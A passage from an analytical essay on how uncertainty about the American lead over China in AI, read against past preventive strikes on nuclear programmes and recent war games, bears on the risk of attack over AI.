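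The main disagreement before the attack of June 2025 was about Iran's intentions. Inspectors had measured more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran could have enriched further for several bombs. But in March Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a weapon within a year, or even a few months. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment and said Iran had been very close to a bomb. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

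These statements were partly about different things. A country can be close to having the means to build a bomb without having decided to build one. Netanyahu and Trump gave more weight to the means, which were easier to measure and could have been used quickly if Iran decided to build a bomb. Israel had also badly weakened Iran's air defences before the American bombers arrived, so the bombers faced unusually little risk.

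Officials disagreed about what the attack had achieved. Trump said it had obliterated the sites. In a leaked preliminary report, analysts at the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated with low confidence that it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of up to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

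On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, beginning a much larger war. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme, but in written testimony to the Senate that March, Gabbard reported that Iran had made no effort since the June strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability. The two governments also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and weaken its rulers, so the nuclear programme alone does not explain the war. Still, an intelligence judgement that enrichment had stopped did not prevent it.

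### Which doubts went with restraint

Across these cases, doubt did not consistently go with either attack or restraint. Governments attacked Germany, Iraq and Iran while they had serious doubts about how close a bomb was or whether the target state meant to build one. The United States held back from attacking China and Syria, though its doubts were no greater. The attackers usually feared what would happen if they waited and had either a target they could reach or a war already in progress.

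Doubt about whether an attack would work is more likely to have restrained governments, as when Robert Johnson warned about unidentified Chinese targets. But the United States attacked Iran's programme in 2025 although it could not be sure of destroying the uranium or finding every facility. Delaying the programme was apparently enough, whereas the first strike that Kaysen planned in 1961 had to destroy almost everything.

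Attacks also created some of the doubt that preceded later attacks. Iraq hid more of its programme after the 1981 attack, inspectors lost access to the programme after the 1998 bombing, and Iran restricted inspections after the attacks of June 2025. In each case the attackers knew less about the programme afterwards, and the United States later attacked the same country. Other disputes contributed to those wars, but a government that attacks to end its uncertainty about a rival may be more uncertain a year later.

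None of the attackers in the table faced nuclear retaliation from its target. Some American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, but governments have almost always refrained from attacking nuclear-armed states. Fuhrmann records one exception, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed.

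This limits what the cases imply for an AI leader whose rival has a second-strike force. They show that governments will accept a great deal of doubt when a failed attack would do them fairly little harm, which is a reason to worry about covert sabotage of AI projects. They give much less reason to expect an open attack on a nuclear power's data centres, because the governments that bombed Osirak, al Kibar and Iran's enrichment plants did not have to fear losing their own cities if they were wrong.

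## How well the American lead over China in AI is known

An American president can't measure the country's lead over China in AI by watching a single site, whereas Israel knew where the Osirak and al Kibar reactors were before it bombed them. Most public estimates of the lead come from giving American and Chinese models the same tests. In 2026, most of these estimates put China four to nine months behind, although in July some analysts thought the gap had almost closed.

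### The latest estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the best public American models (CAISI 2026). In July it judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months (CAISI 2026).

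The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The newest results behind that average appear to date from late 2025. More recently, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but this figure is still only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison of hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025.

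Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made the American lead look much smaller. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in one coding test. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". But Fedasiuk also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

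A week after K3's release, American and British testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two strongest models did so in six and seven of theirs. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages. A full exploit of such a flaw lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The best American models produced full exploits for about 20 of the flaws, and K3 produced none.

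Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations inferred a six-month gap from this assessment, but that figure does not appear in its text. The testers based K3's overall cyber score on the 41 browser flaws alone, so that score is less certain than those of other models.

Later estimates were also close to six months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in a widely used ranking as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, Jake Sullivan put the lead at about six months. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s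 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that new American restrictions might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Chinese or open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Public models, many tests | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
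| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open against closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open against closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July 2026 | McGuire's judgement | 6–8 months |
| The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | Sullivan's judgement | About 6 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 months |

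The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these people have probably seen the same few sets of test results, and Sullivan gave no method for the October figure. If the tests share a flaw, the expert judgements probably have it too.

### How test scores become months

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions:

1. It gives many models the same tasks. The chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro used 35 models and 16 sets of tests.
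2. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that a model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − capability)).
3. It looks for the date when American models reached the capability of the best Chinese model. The time since then is the gap.

CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That difference multiplies the odds by roughly 13. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

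Epoch AI's published scores can be used to calculate the American lead in months. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model on 25 July 2025, and it scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. The first American model to do at least as well was OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April and scored 146.8. That makes the gap 100 days, or a little over three months. The gap is four months if counted from the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. That model scored 144.0 and was the last American record-holder that Qwen3 had beaten.

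The error in the score matters more than the choice of starting date. Epoch AI gives a range of 141.9 to 148.4 for Qwen3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, the gap was seven months, because an American model had already passed that score in December 2024. If it is at the top, Qwen3 beat both o3 and Grok 4, an American model released the same month as Qwen3, and the gap was a few weeks at most. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty about the gap, because the models took many of the same tests and some of the error probably affects them all. An average over many models is also steadier than one comparison. But a government that reacts to each new release is relying on estimates about as uncertain as this one.

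The number of months that a given gap in points represents also varies, because the best scores rise in jumps. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 would equal almost seven months, but Epoch measured four. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points.

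### Which tests, and on which day

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's results for the same model gave eight months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI had committed itself to a set of tests beforehand and included some that were not public. That makes CAISI's figure more believable. The size of the disagreement comes mainly from tests on which the models differ greatly:

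| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The first three tests are close to saturated, meaning that good models solve nearly everything and the tests can no longer separate them. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that on much harder mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39% while some American models came close to 90%, a gap that does not appear in the contest results. It also reports that K3 ranked first, ahead of every American model, at building the visible parts of websites.

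Saturation helps explain why Stanford's annual AI survey found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that result in April, a few weeks before CAISI published its figure of eight months. Saturation will also make the leader's progress harder to see. Once American models score 90% on the hardest problems available, further improvement will barely raise their scores, and a rival that reaches 90% later will seem to have caught up.

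METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in November 2026 that the capabilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete in half of its attempts, counted in hours of skilled human work. On new and harder tasks, public models had reached up to 27 hours. Each of these tasks takes a person days to attempt, so building enough of them to compare two countries' models precisely is slow and expensive.

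The size of the measured lead also depends on the date, because a Chinese model compares best on the day it is released and then falls behind until the next one. If a laboratory is six months behind on release day and releases a major model every six months, it will be 12 months behind just before its next release. Other Chinese laboratories release models in between, which partly offsets this effect, but K3 still fell from third to ninth in two months. A president briefed in July and again in September could have heard very different accounts of the same rivalry.

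Other errors make Chinese models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its testing methods to them. A military that had adapted a model for one purpose might get better results from it than AISI did.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Suppose public American models are six months ahead. If American companies hold their best models back for three months and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one, the real lead is eight months. If the delays are reversed, the real lead is four months.

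The American government could ask its own companies how long they wait before releasing a model, but it has to guess about Chinese companies. Those companies have had good reason to release quickly, because they want customers and attention, and this suggests that they are not hiding much. That may change. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released. If they did, China would appear to fall behind in public tests, even if it had not.

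American secrecy can widen the real gap as well as hide it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that rivals cannot learn from the outputs of a model that a company keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers.

### Distillation

Chinese developers often train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a case in which Shanghai researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used them to train one of Alibaba's models further. Distillation adds two kinds of doubt about the American lead.

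One uncertainty is whether test scores are a good guide to wider ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller one, the small model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%. On difficult science questions, it scored 49%, compared with R1's 72%. Distillation can therefore nearly close the gap on one test while leaving a large gap on another. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be better at benchmarks than at other work, and thezvi suspects this is true of K3. If so, K3's high rankings understate the American lead.

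The other doubt is how much of China's progress would continue without American models to copy. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a model a useful start in learning to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation could let a laboratory use several times less computing power, but doubts that this would make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

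Recent events partly support the American official. Z.ai has missed the November date it planned for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But this is one person's account of one model, and in the same month the company released a smaller model that it says performs like models three or four times its size.

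How much a leader should fear a rival depends partly on how much the rival copies. A rival that mostly copies can stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake, since it has nothing to copy once it draws level. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A leader that knew this might feel able to spend more time on safety.

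### Chips, deployment and military use

The American lead in chips is larger than the lead in models, but it is also uncertain. The Harvard Crimson reported Sullivan as saying that China makes only about 4% as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres bring its effective share to nearly 40%. The gap in spending is also wide. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

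American policy could widen the gap. A licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot expects that if it lost this access completely, it would release major models a year or more apart instead of every six months. Even before the rule, Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, had suggested that the gap might be growing. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term, when China may make more of its own chips.

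China may be doing better at putting AI to use. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that America, which has bet on having the most advanced models, could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. The CNAS report found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones and were spreading into manufacturing, energy and cars. If the replacement doctrine is right, this kind of advantage matters most.

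Test scores are least informative about military use. CNAS judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy needs and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment. A country six months behind in models could be ahead in military AI if its forces adopted them sooner, or could equally be further behind if they adopted them later. Neither government publishes enough to show which is the case.

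### What each side can see

Both countries can observe much of the physical side of AI, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and chip purchases leave records. But Sullivan's figures imply that a count of only Chinese-made chips would omit about nine-tenths of the computing power available to China. The White House has said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, where an inventory of data centres inside China would not have included them.

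Public models are the easiest to examine. The best Chinese ones are mostly open, so American testers can download them and run them as often as they like. Chinese testers can query closed American models only through the companies that run them, but that is enough to measure the models' abilities.

Outsiders can't see most algorithms and internal models. DeepSeek has published some important techniques, and researchers who change jobs take others with them. People inside companies also talk, which is how Reuters learned that Z.ai's model was late. But none of this would reliably reveal a breakthrough that a laboratory wanted to hide. An analyst who knows how many chips a Chinese company has can estimate what it might build, but the same kind of inference misled American analysts about Soviet missiles in 1961.

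### What six months is worth

A six-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months in 2026. At that rate, a rival six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long, or eight to nine hours if the best American models can handle 27-hour tasks. If doubling took a year, the rival could complete tasks about 70% as long as the leader's. thezvi made this point about K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

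The gap in ability can therefore grow even while the gap in months stays the same. Errors in estimating the gap in months also matter more, because being wrong by three months now means being wrong about ability by a factor of nearly two.

### What a leader could responsibly say

As of December 2026, China's best public models are probably four to nine months behind American models on broad tests, and six or seven months is a fair single estimate. The gap is close to zero in some kinds of work and much larger in others, and it may be widening as the new restrictions take effect.

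The range should be wider for each country's best systems, including unreleased ones. Two to 12 months seems reasonable, but this is a judgement, since outsiders have no test results for those systems. The NATO officials' record of overconfidence suggests that even this range may be too narrow.

This much doubt about the lead would not by itself encourage an attack in the worked calculation, where an attack needed a lead of at least 12 months to succeed. If there is a 90% chance that the lead is between 2 and 12 months, the best estimate is seven months, with a standard deviation of about three. The chance that the lead is long enough is then about 5%, too low to justify even the cheap sabotage, which needed a 20% chance.

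But the 12-month requirement is itself uncertain. If it has the standard deviation of six months used earlier, the chance of success rises to about 23%, which is still far below the 75% needed for the open attack but enough for the sabotage. In this illustrative example, uncertainty about what a lead can achieve matters more than uncertainty about its length, and further tests of Chinese models would do little to resolve what a lead can achieve.

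## Scenario studies and war games of attack over AI

Even a president who knew the exact length of the American lead in AI would have to guess what that lead could achieve in a conflict. Nobody has fought a war over AI, so researchers have imagined how one might start, and RAND has asked people to advise a president in a hypothetical crisis. Several of these researchers think war is unlikely, but they disagree about whether uncertainty makes it more or less likely.

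### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which states might attack one another over AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. A RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

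Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which the study's analysis rests:

1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how well the possible preventive actions would work
3. what those actions would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes expecting it to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

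A leader may be unsure about all four variables, though uncertainty is not itself one of them. The study found the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. A leader who doubts any of this has less reason to attack. Doubt about whether an attack would work, or how much the attacker would lose, should also discourage open war, though it matters less for sabotage that puts little at risk. Doubt about whether conflict is inevitable gives a leader a reason to wait and find out, as British leaders did with Hitler in Powell's account.

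The four variables also suggest why a government might be more tempted to attack to keep its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. Before anyone has AGI, officials can dismiss it as speculation. A government that had AGI would have seen what it could do, and might have used it to develop better cyberweapons, which would make an attack easier and more likely to work. But the United States had seen what the atomic bomb could do and still did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. That history is consistent with a low absolute risk of attack, and is a reason not to treat "relatively more likely" as a prediction.

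An AGI monopoly might also end before it gave the leader much military advantage. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. A rival only six months behind would have its own AGI long before the leader had rebuilt its forces around the technology. If the leader attacked during those six months, it would rely mostly on the forces it had before AGI.

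Cyberweapons might be an exception, because a state can put new software to use much faster than new missiles or submarines. Sabotage could also be tempting, because delaying the rival by a year would extend a six-month monopoly to 18 months. Clark similarly argues that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, states may feel they have time to catch up, but if it improves itself and changes the balance of power quickly, preventive attacks become more likely.

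The leader may not know whether it has a monopoly on AGI. CNAS (2026) examines the choices that the United States and China would face in different phases, from neither having AGI to both having it. A real government would have trouble telling these phases apart. A company in its own country might claim to have AGI when it did not, or the rival might have built AGI in secret. If the leader attacked to protect a monopoly it had already lost, the rival could use AGI to respond.

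### What leaders believe about AGI

Mueller thinks deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it. A leader might attack over a decisive advantage that does not exist, or ignore a real one. Clark similarly thinks conflict over AI depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will be immensely powerful.

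Clark asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, given that those who believe it may be more willing to attack. Mueller recommends that a country leading the race avoid overselling AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. But he notes that the American government has little influence on perceptions of AGI compared with companies that want to attract investment. Those companies' claims might frighten a rival, and the leading country's own officials, more than the evidence justifies.

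Mueller expects AI to make events less predictable, but thinks this may not be a severe problem because leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. That restraint depends on leaders recognizing the risk, and a government as overconfident as the NATO officials in the earlier survey could take a very large risk that it believed was small. Mueller himself says that major wars usually owe a good deal to poor decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information.

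Risk aversion also doesn't clearly favor either waiting or attacking when waiting looks dangerous. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and can imagine China's leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. A leader that merely doubts the length of its lead is in a better position. To attack out of similar desperation, it would have to believe both that its rival was about to overtake it and that an attack would prevent this.

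### Is confidence more dangerous than doubt?

Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be justifiably confident of winning, because progress will speed up and its direction will become harder to predict as AI takes over more AI research. States also don't know their rivals' test scores, or what their rivals have stolen or already compromised. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Nobody knows whether new methods of surveillance will suddenly remove some of these doubts, or whether new AI capabilities will add others.

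Drexler then considers what would happen if one side's AI became so much better that there was no longer any doubt about who would win a conflict. The side that saw itself losing, rightly or wrongly, would regard this as a threat to its existence and might respond with nuclear weapons. He suggests it could explode one high above the ocean near the leader's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the victim would respond in the same way. So "the very prospect of gaining confidence in winning" could be dangerous.

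This argument is strongest for open war between nuclear powers, where a leader needs a high chance of success. In the worked calculation, if waiting was safe, better intelligence made a very unsure leader more likely to attack openly but less likely to attempt sabotage.

Leaders may be confident even when confidence is unjustified, so they will not necessarily hold back. The danger that Drexler describes comes mainly from the weaker side's belief that it is losing. If the leader alone knew how far ahead it was, that danger would not arise until the rival found out or inferred it from the leader's behaviour.

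Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory that war results from private information and commitment problems. Delaney thinks greater uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities probably raises the risk of war, because two sides without common knowledge of their relative strength find it harder to agree on a deal.

This argument is missing a step, because in Fearon's model doubt shared by both sides does not prevent a deal. The outcome depends on whether secrecy about AI tends to make both sides optimistic or both sides cautious.

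Rendall and colleagues think uncertainty could make both sides optimistic. Because AI is hard to count, the two sides may judge the balance of power differently, and both may go to war expecting a good chance of winning. One side might not know, for example, that the other had already hacked its systems. Fearon, in a chapter on AGI, sees the risk of hidden hacking as a reason for caution, because a government that doubts its own systems will be less willing to start a complicated military operation.

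The Cold War evidence gives more support to caution. American officials misjudged Soviet capabilities in 1949 and 1961, but these errors did not make military planners optimistic about war. The same may not be true of sabotage, or of an ultimatum that the leader expects the rival to accept.

Delaney regards commitment problems as the more serious cause of war. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could not hold it to its earlier promises once it had that advantage, so they might prefer to fight beforehand. States that are less sure superintelligence would bring such an advantage have less reason to fight early, so this doubt should reduce the risk of war.

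One reader replied to Delaney that the chance was below 10%, because even a superintelligence would struggle to eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually, as they did with ordinary computers. If officials think this way, they will have less reason to attack, even if they are wrong.

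These disagreements partly concern different kinds of doubt. Doubt about the rival's present strength can prevent a deal if it leaves the two sides with conflicting expectations. Doubt about whether AGI would be decisive makes the future less frightening and a deal less urgent. Delaney recommends more transparency about AI capabilities but recognises that it could backfire if a country learns that its rival is more advanced than it had feared.

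### How a rival might respond

A leader also has to guess what its rival will do if it sees the leader pulling ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a leader might decide not to race for a decisive advantage because its rival would wreck the attempt.

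The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of attack over AI is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Poor intelligence about the other's progress makes an attack harder still. This uncertainty restrains the state that is behind, but it may encourage the leader to keep racing, because the leader has less reason to expect a response.

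A smaller attack would be easier to carry out and could be hard for the leader to deter. Mueller points out that a state losing the AI race might gladly accept an exchange of sabotage, as a chess player would trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than damaging the rival's AI in return. It would also have to identify the attacker, which could be difficult after a subtle cyberattack.

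The leader's AI is worth more than the rival's, so the leader has more to lose from an exchange of attacks that does similar damage to both sides. This should make it reluctant to start one, and more so the larger it believes its lead to be. If it doubts its lead, the exchange looks more even and it has less reason to hold back. Root's model, which predicts mutual sabotage, leaves out this difference between leader and rival.

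A leader that expects sabotage might instead strike at the rival's means of attack. Mueller treats this as an extension of defence, but warns that it could start a major war. Alternatively, the leader could make its own AI harder to destroy by spreading it over more data centres, keeping spare capacity, or concealing important sites. These measures pose little threat to anyone else, but they cost money and may slow AI progress, and the rival can still look for whatever the leader has left unprotected.

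*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends building this kind of resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It suits a government unsure of its lead, which would want resilience whether it was six months ahead or slightly behind.

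### Reassuring a rival that is also unsure

The leader could also try to convince its rival that there is nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might do this. They use "trampling" to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Reassurance is very difficult if the rival is certain that the United States will gain such an advantage and would want to trample it. It is easier if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it this way.

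An invented example shows how much these doubts could help. Suppose the rival would lose 40 points in a preventive war and 1,000 if it were trampled, and the war would certainly prevent the trampling. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 4%. If it is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the leader must convince it that the chance of restraint is at least 96%. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 40% chance that the leader would get it if so, an 80% chance of restraint is enough.

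The example also shows why it matters whether Delaney or his reader is right about superintelligence. Suppose the leader is certain to develop it first. A rival that thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of bringing a decisive advantage needs to believe there is a 92% chance that the leader will show restraint. If the rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 10%, it needs to believe there is only a 60% chance of restraint.

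Promises alone will not reassure a rival much, because a state that intended to dominate its rivals would make the same ones. Making a sacrifice may not help either. Patell and Guest show that an aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to make a sacrifice that avoids a preventive war. Suppose avoiding the war is worth 40 to either kind of state, and dominating its rivals would gain the aggressive state another 100. A restrained state would sacrifice up to 40, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 140, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the leader make the sacrifice.

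The leader has to attach a penalty to trampling. In this example, the penalty would need to be more than 100 and apply only if the leader broke its promise. Public criticism is unlikely to be enough. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its commitment and get back if it kept it. But if AI brought enormous economic growth, assets that look valuable today might later seem trivial. The assets would also have to be held where a dominant state could not seize them.

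Even a sincere commitment might not last, because governments change and officials may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore consider building restraint into the AI, so that it lacks the abilities needed for trampling or refuses to help. Developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also need to check that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, and that its safe systems had not helped to invent weapons or build less restrained successors.

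Such checks might also require the leader to reveal how capable its most advanced systems were in order to prove them harmless. Doubt about those capabilities had kept the rival calm, and the checks could remove it before they had fully reassured the rival. A leader that wants to be trusted may therefore do better to start with regular talks and limits on what it would do, and open its laboratories later. Patell and Guest think that continuing diplomacy could help each side notice changes in the other's aims, though private assurances would still be easy to give. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

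Patell and Guest note that if the rival expects to catch up later, it needs to trust the leader only until then, so reassurance might have to work only temporarily. But the rival's expectation of catching up might also provoke the leader into a preventive attack.

### A crisis that starts elsewhere

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a war just to stop the other's AI. But they compare the possible stakes to those of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI was rapidly producing better AI (an "intelligence explosion").

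The other route to war that Rendall and colleagues describe begins with Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely cause of conflict between the United States and China. They fear an AI race would make a crisis there harder to contain. Officials would have to decide quickly while sorting through large amounts of AI-generated information, and even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quick to use force.

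Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry in such a war even if AI had not caused it. Uncertainty about the lead would then restrain the leader much less than in peacetime, because the leader would no longer have to decide whether stopping the rival's AI was worth starting a war. The Allied raids on heavy-water production in Norway are a better precedent for this situation than the American decision not to attack China in 1964. The leader would still have reason to limit what it attacked if its opponent had nuclear weapons.

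### What players did in a war game

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The participants acted as senior officials advising the American president, with someone playing the national security adviser to guide the discussion. The exercise had two turns:

1. American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme meant to achieve AGI within 12 months.
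2. A leading American AI company asked for government support, saying that it had passed a performance threshold that represented AGI.

In the second turn, the United States was ahead if the company was right. Participants had to judge whether to believe the company and whether China's timetable was realistic. They also argued about what was slowing American companies. Many responded to the uncertain lead by trying to extend it, often favouring more investment, looser energy regulations and access to sensitive government data.

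How far participants were willing to go depended on what they thought AGI would bring. Those who expected the first to get it to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China.

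This fits Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI drive behaviour, and Burdette and Demelash's finding that expected first-mover advantages make attack more likely. But the participants already held many of these beliefs before the exercise, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused their recommendations. People who already favoured a hard line on China might also have been more inclined to believe that AGI would be decisive.

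Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would provide a durable advantage, as one would expect if waiting to learn is valuable. But their recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who wanted to bypass normal procedures would have skipped some of the checks that might have resolved their doubts.

The exercise does not isolate the effect of uncertainty about one's own lead. All six runs used the same scenario. The participants advised only the American side and faced no real consequences for being wrong. No public AI war game or survey experiment seems to have varied how much players knew about their lead while keeping everything else the same.

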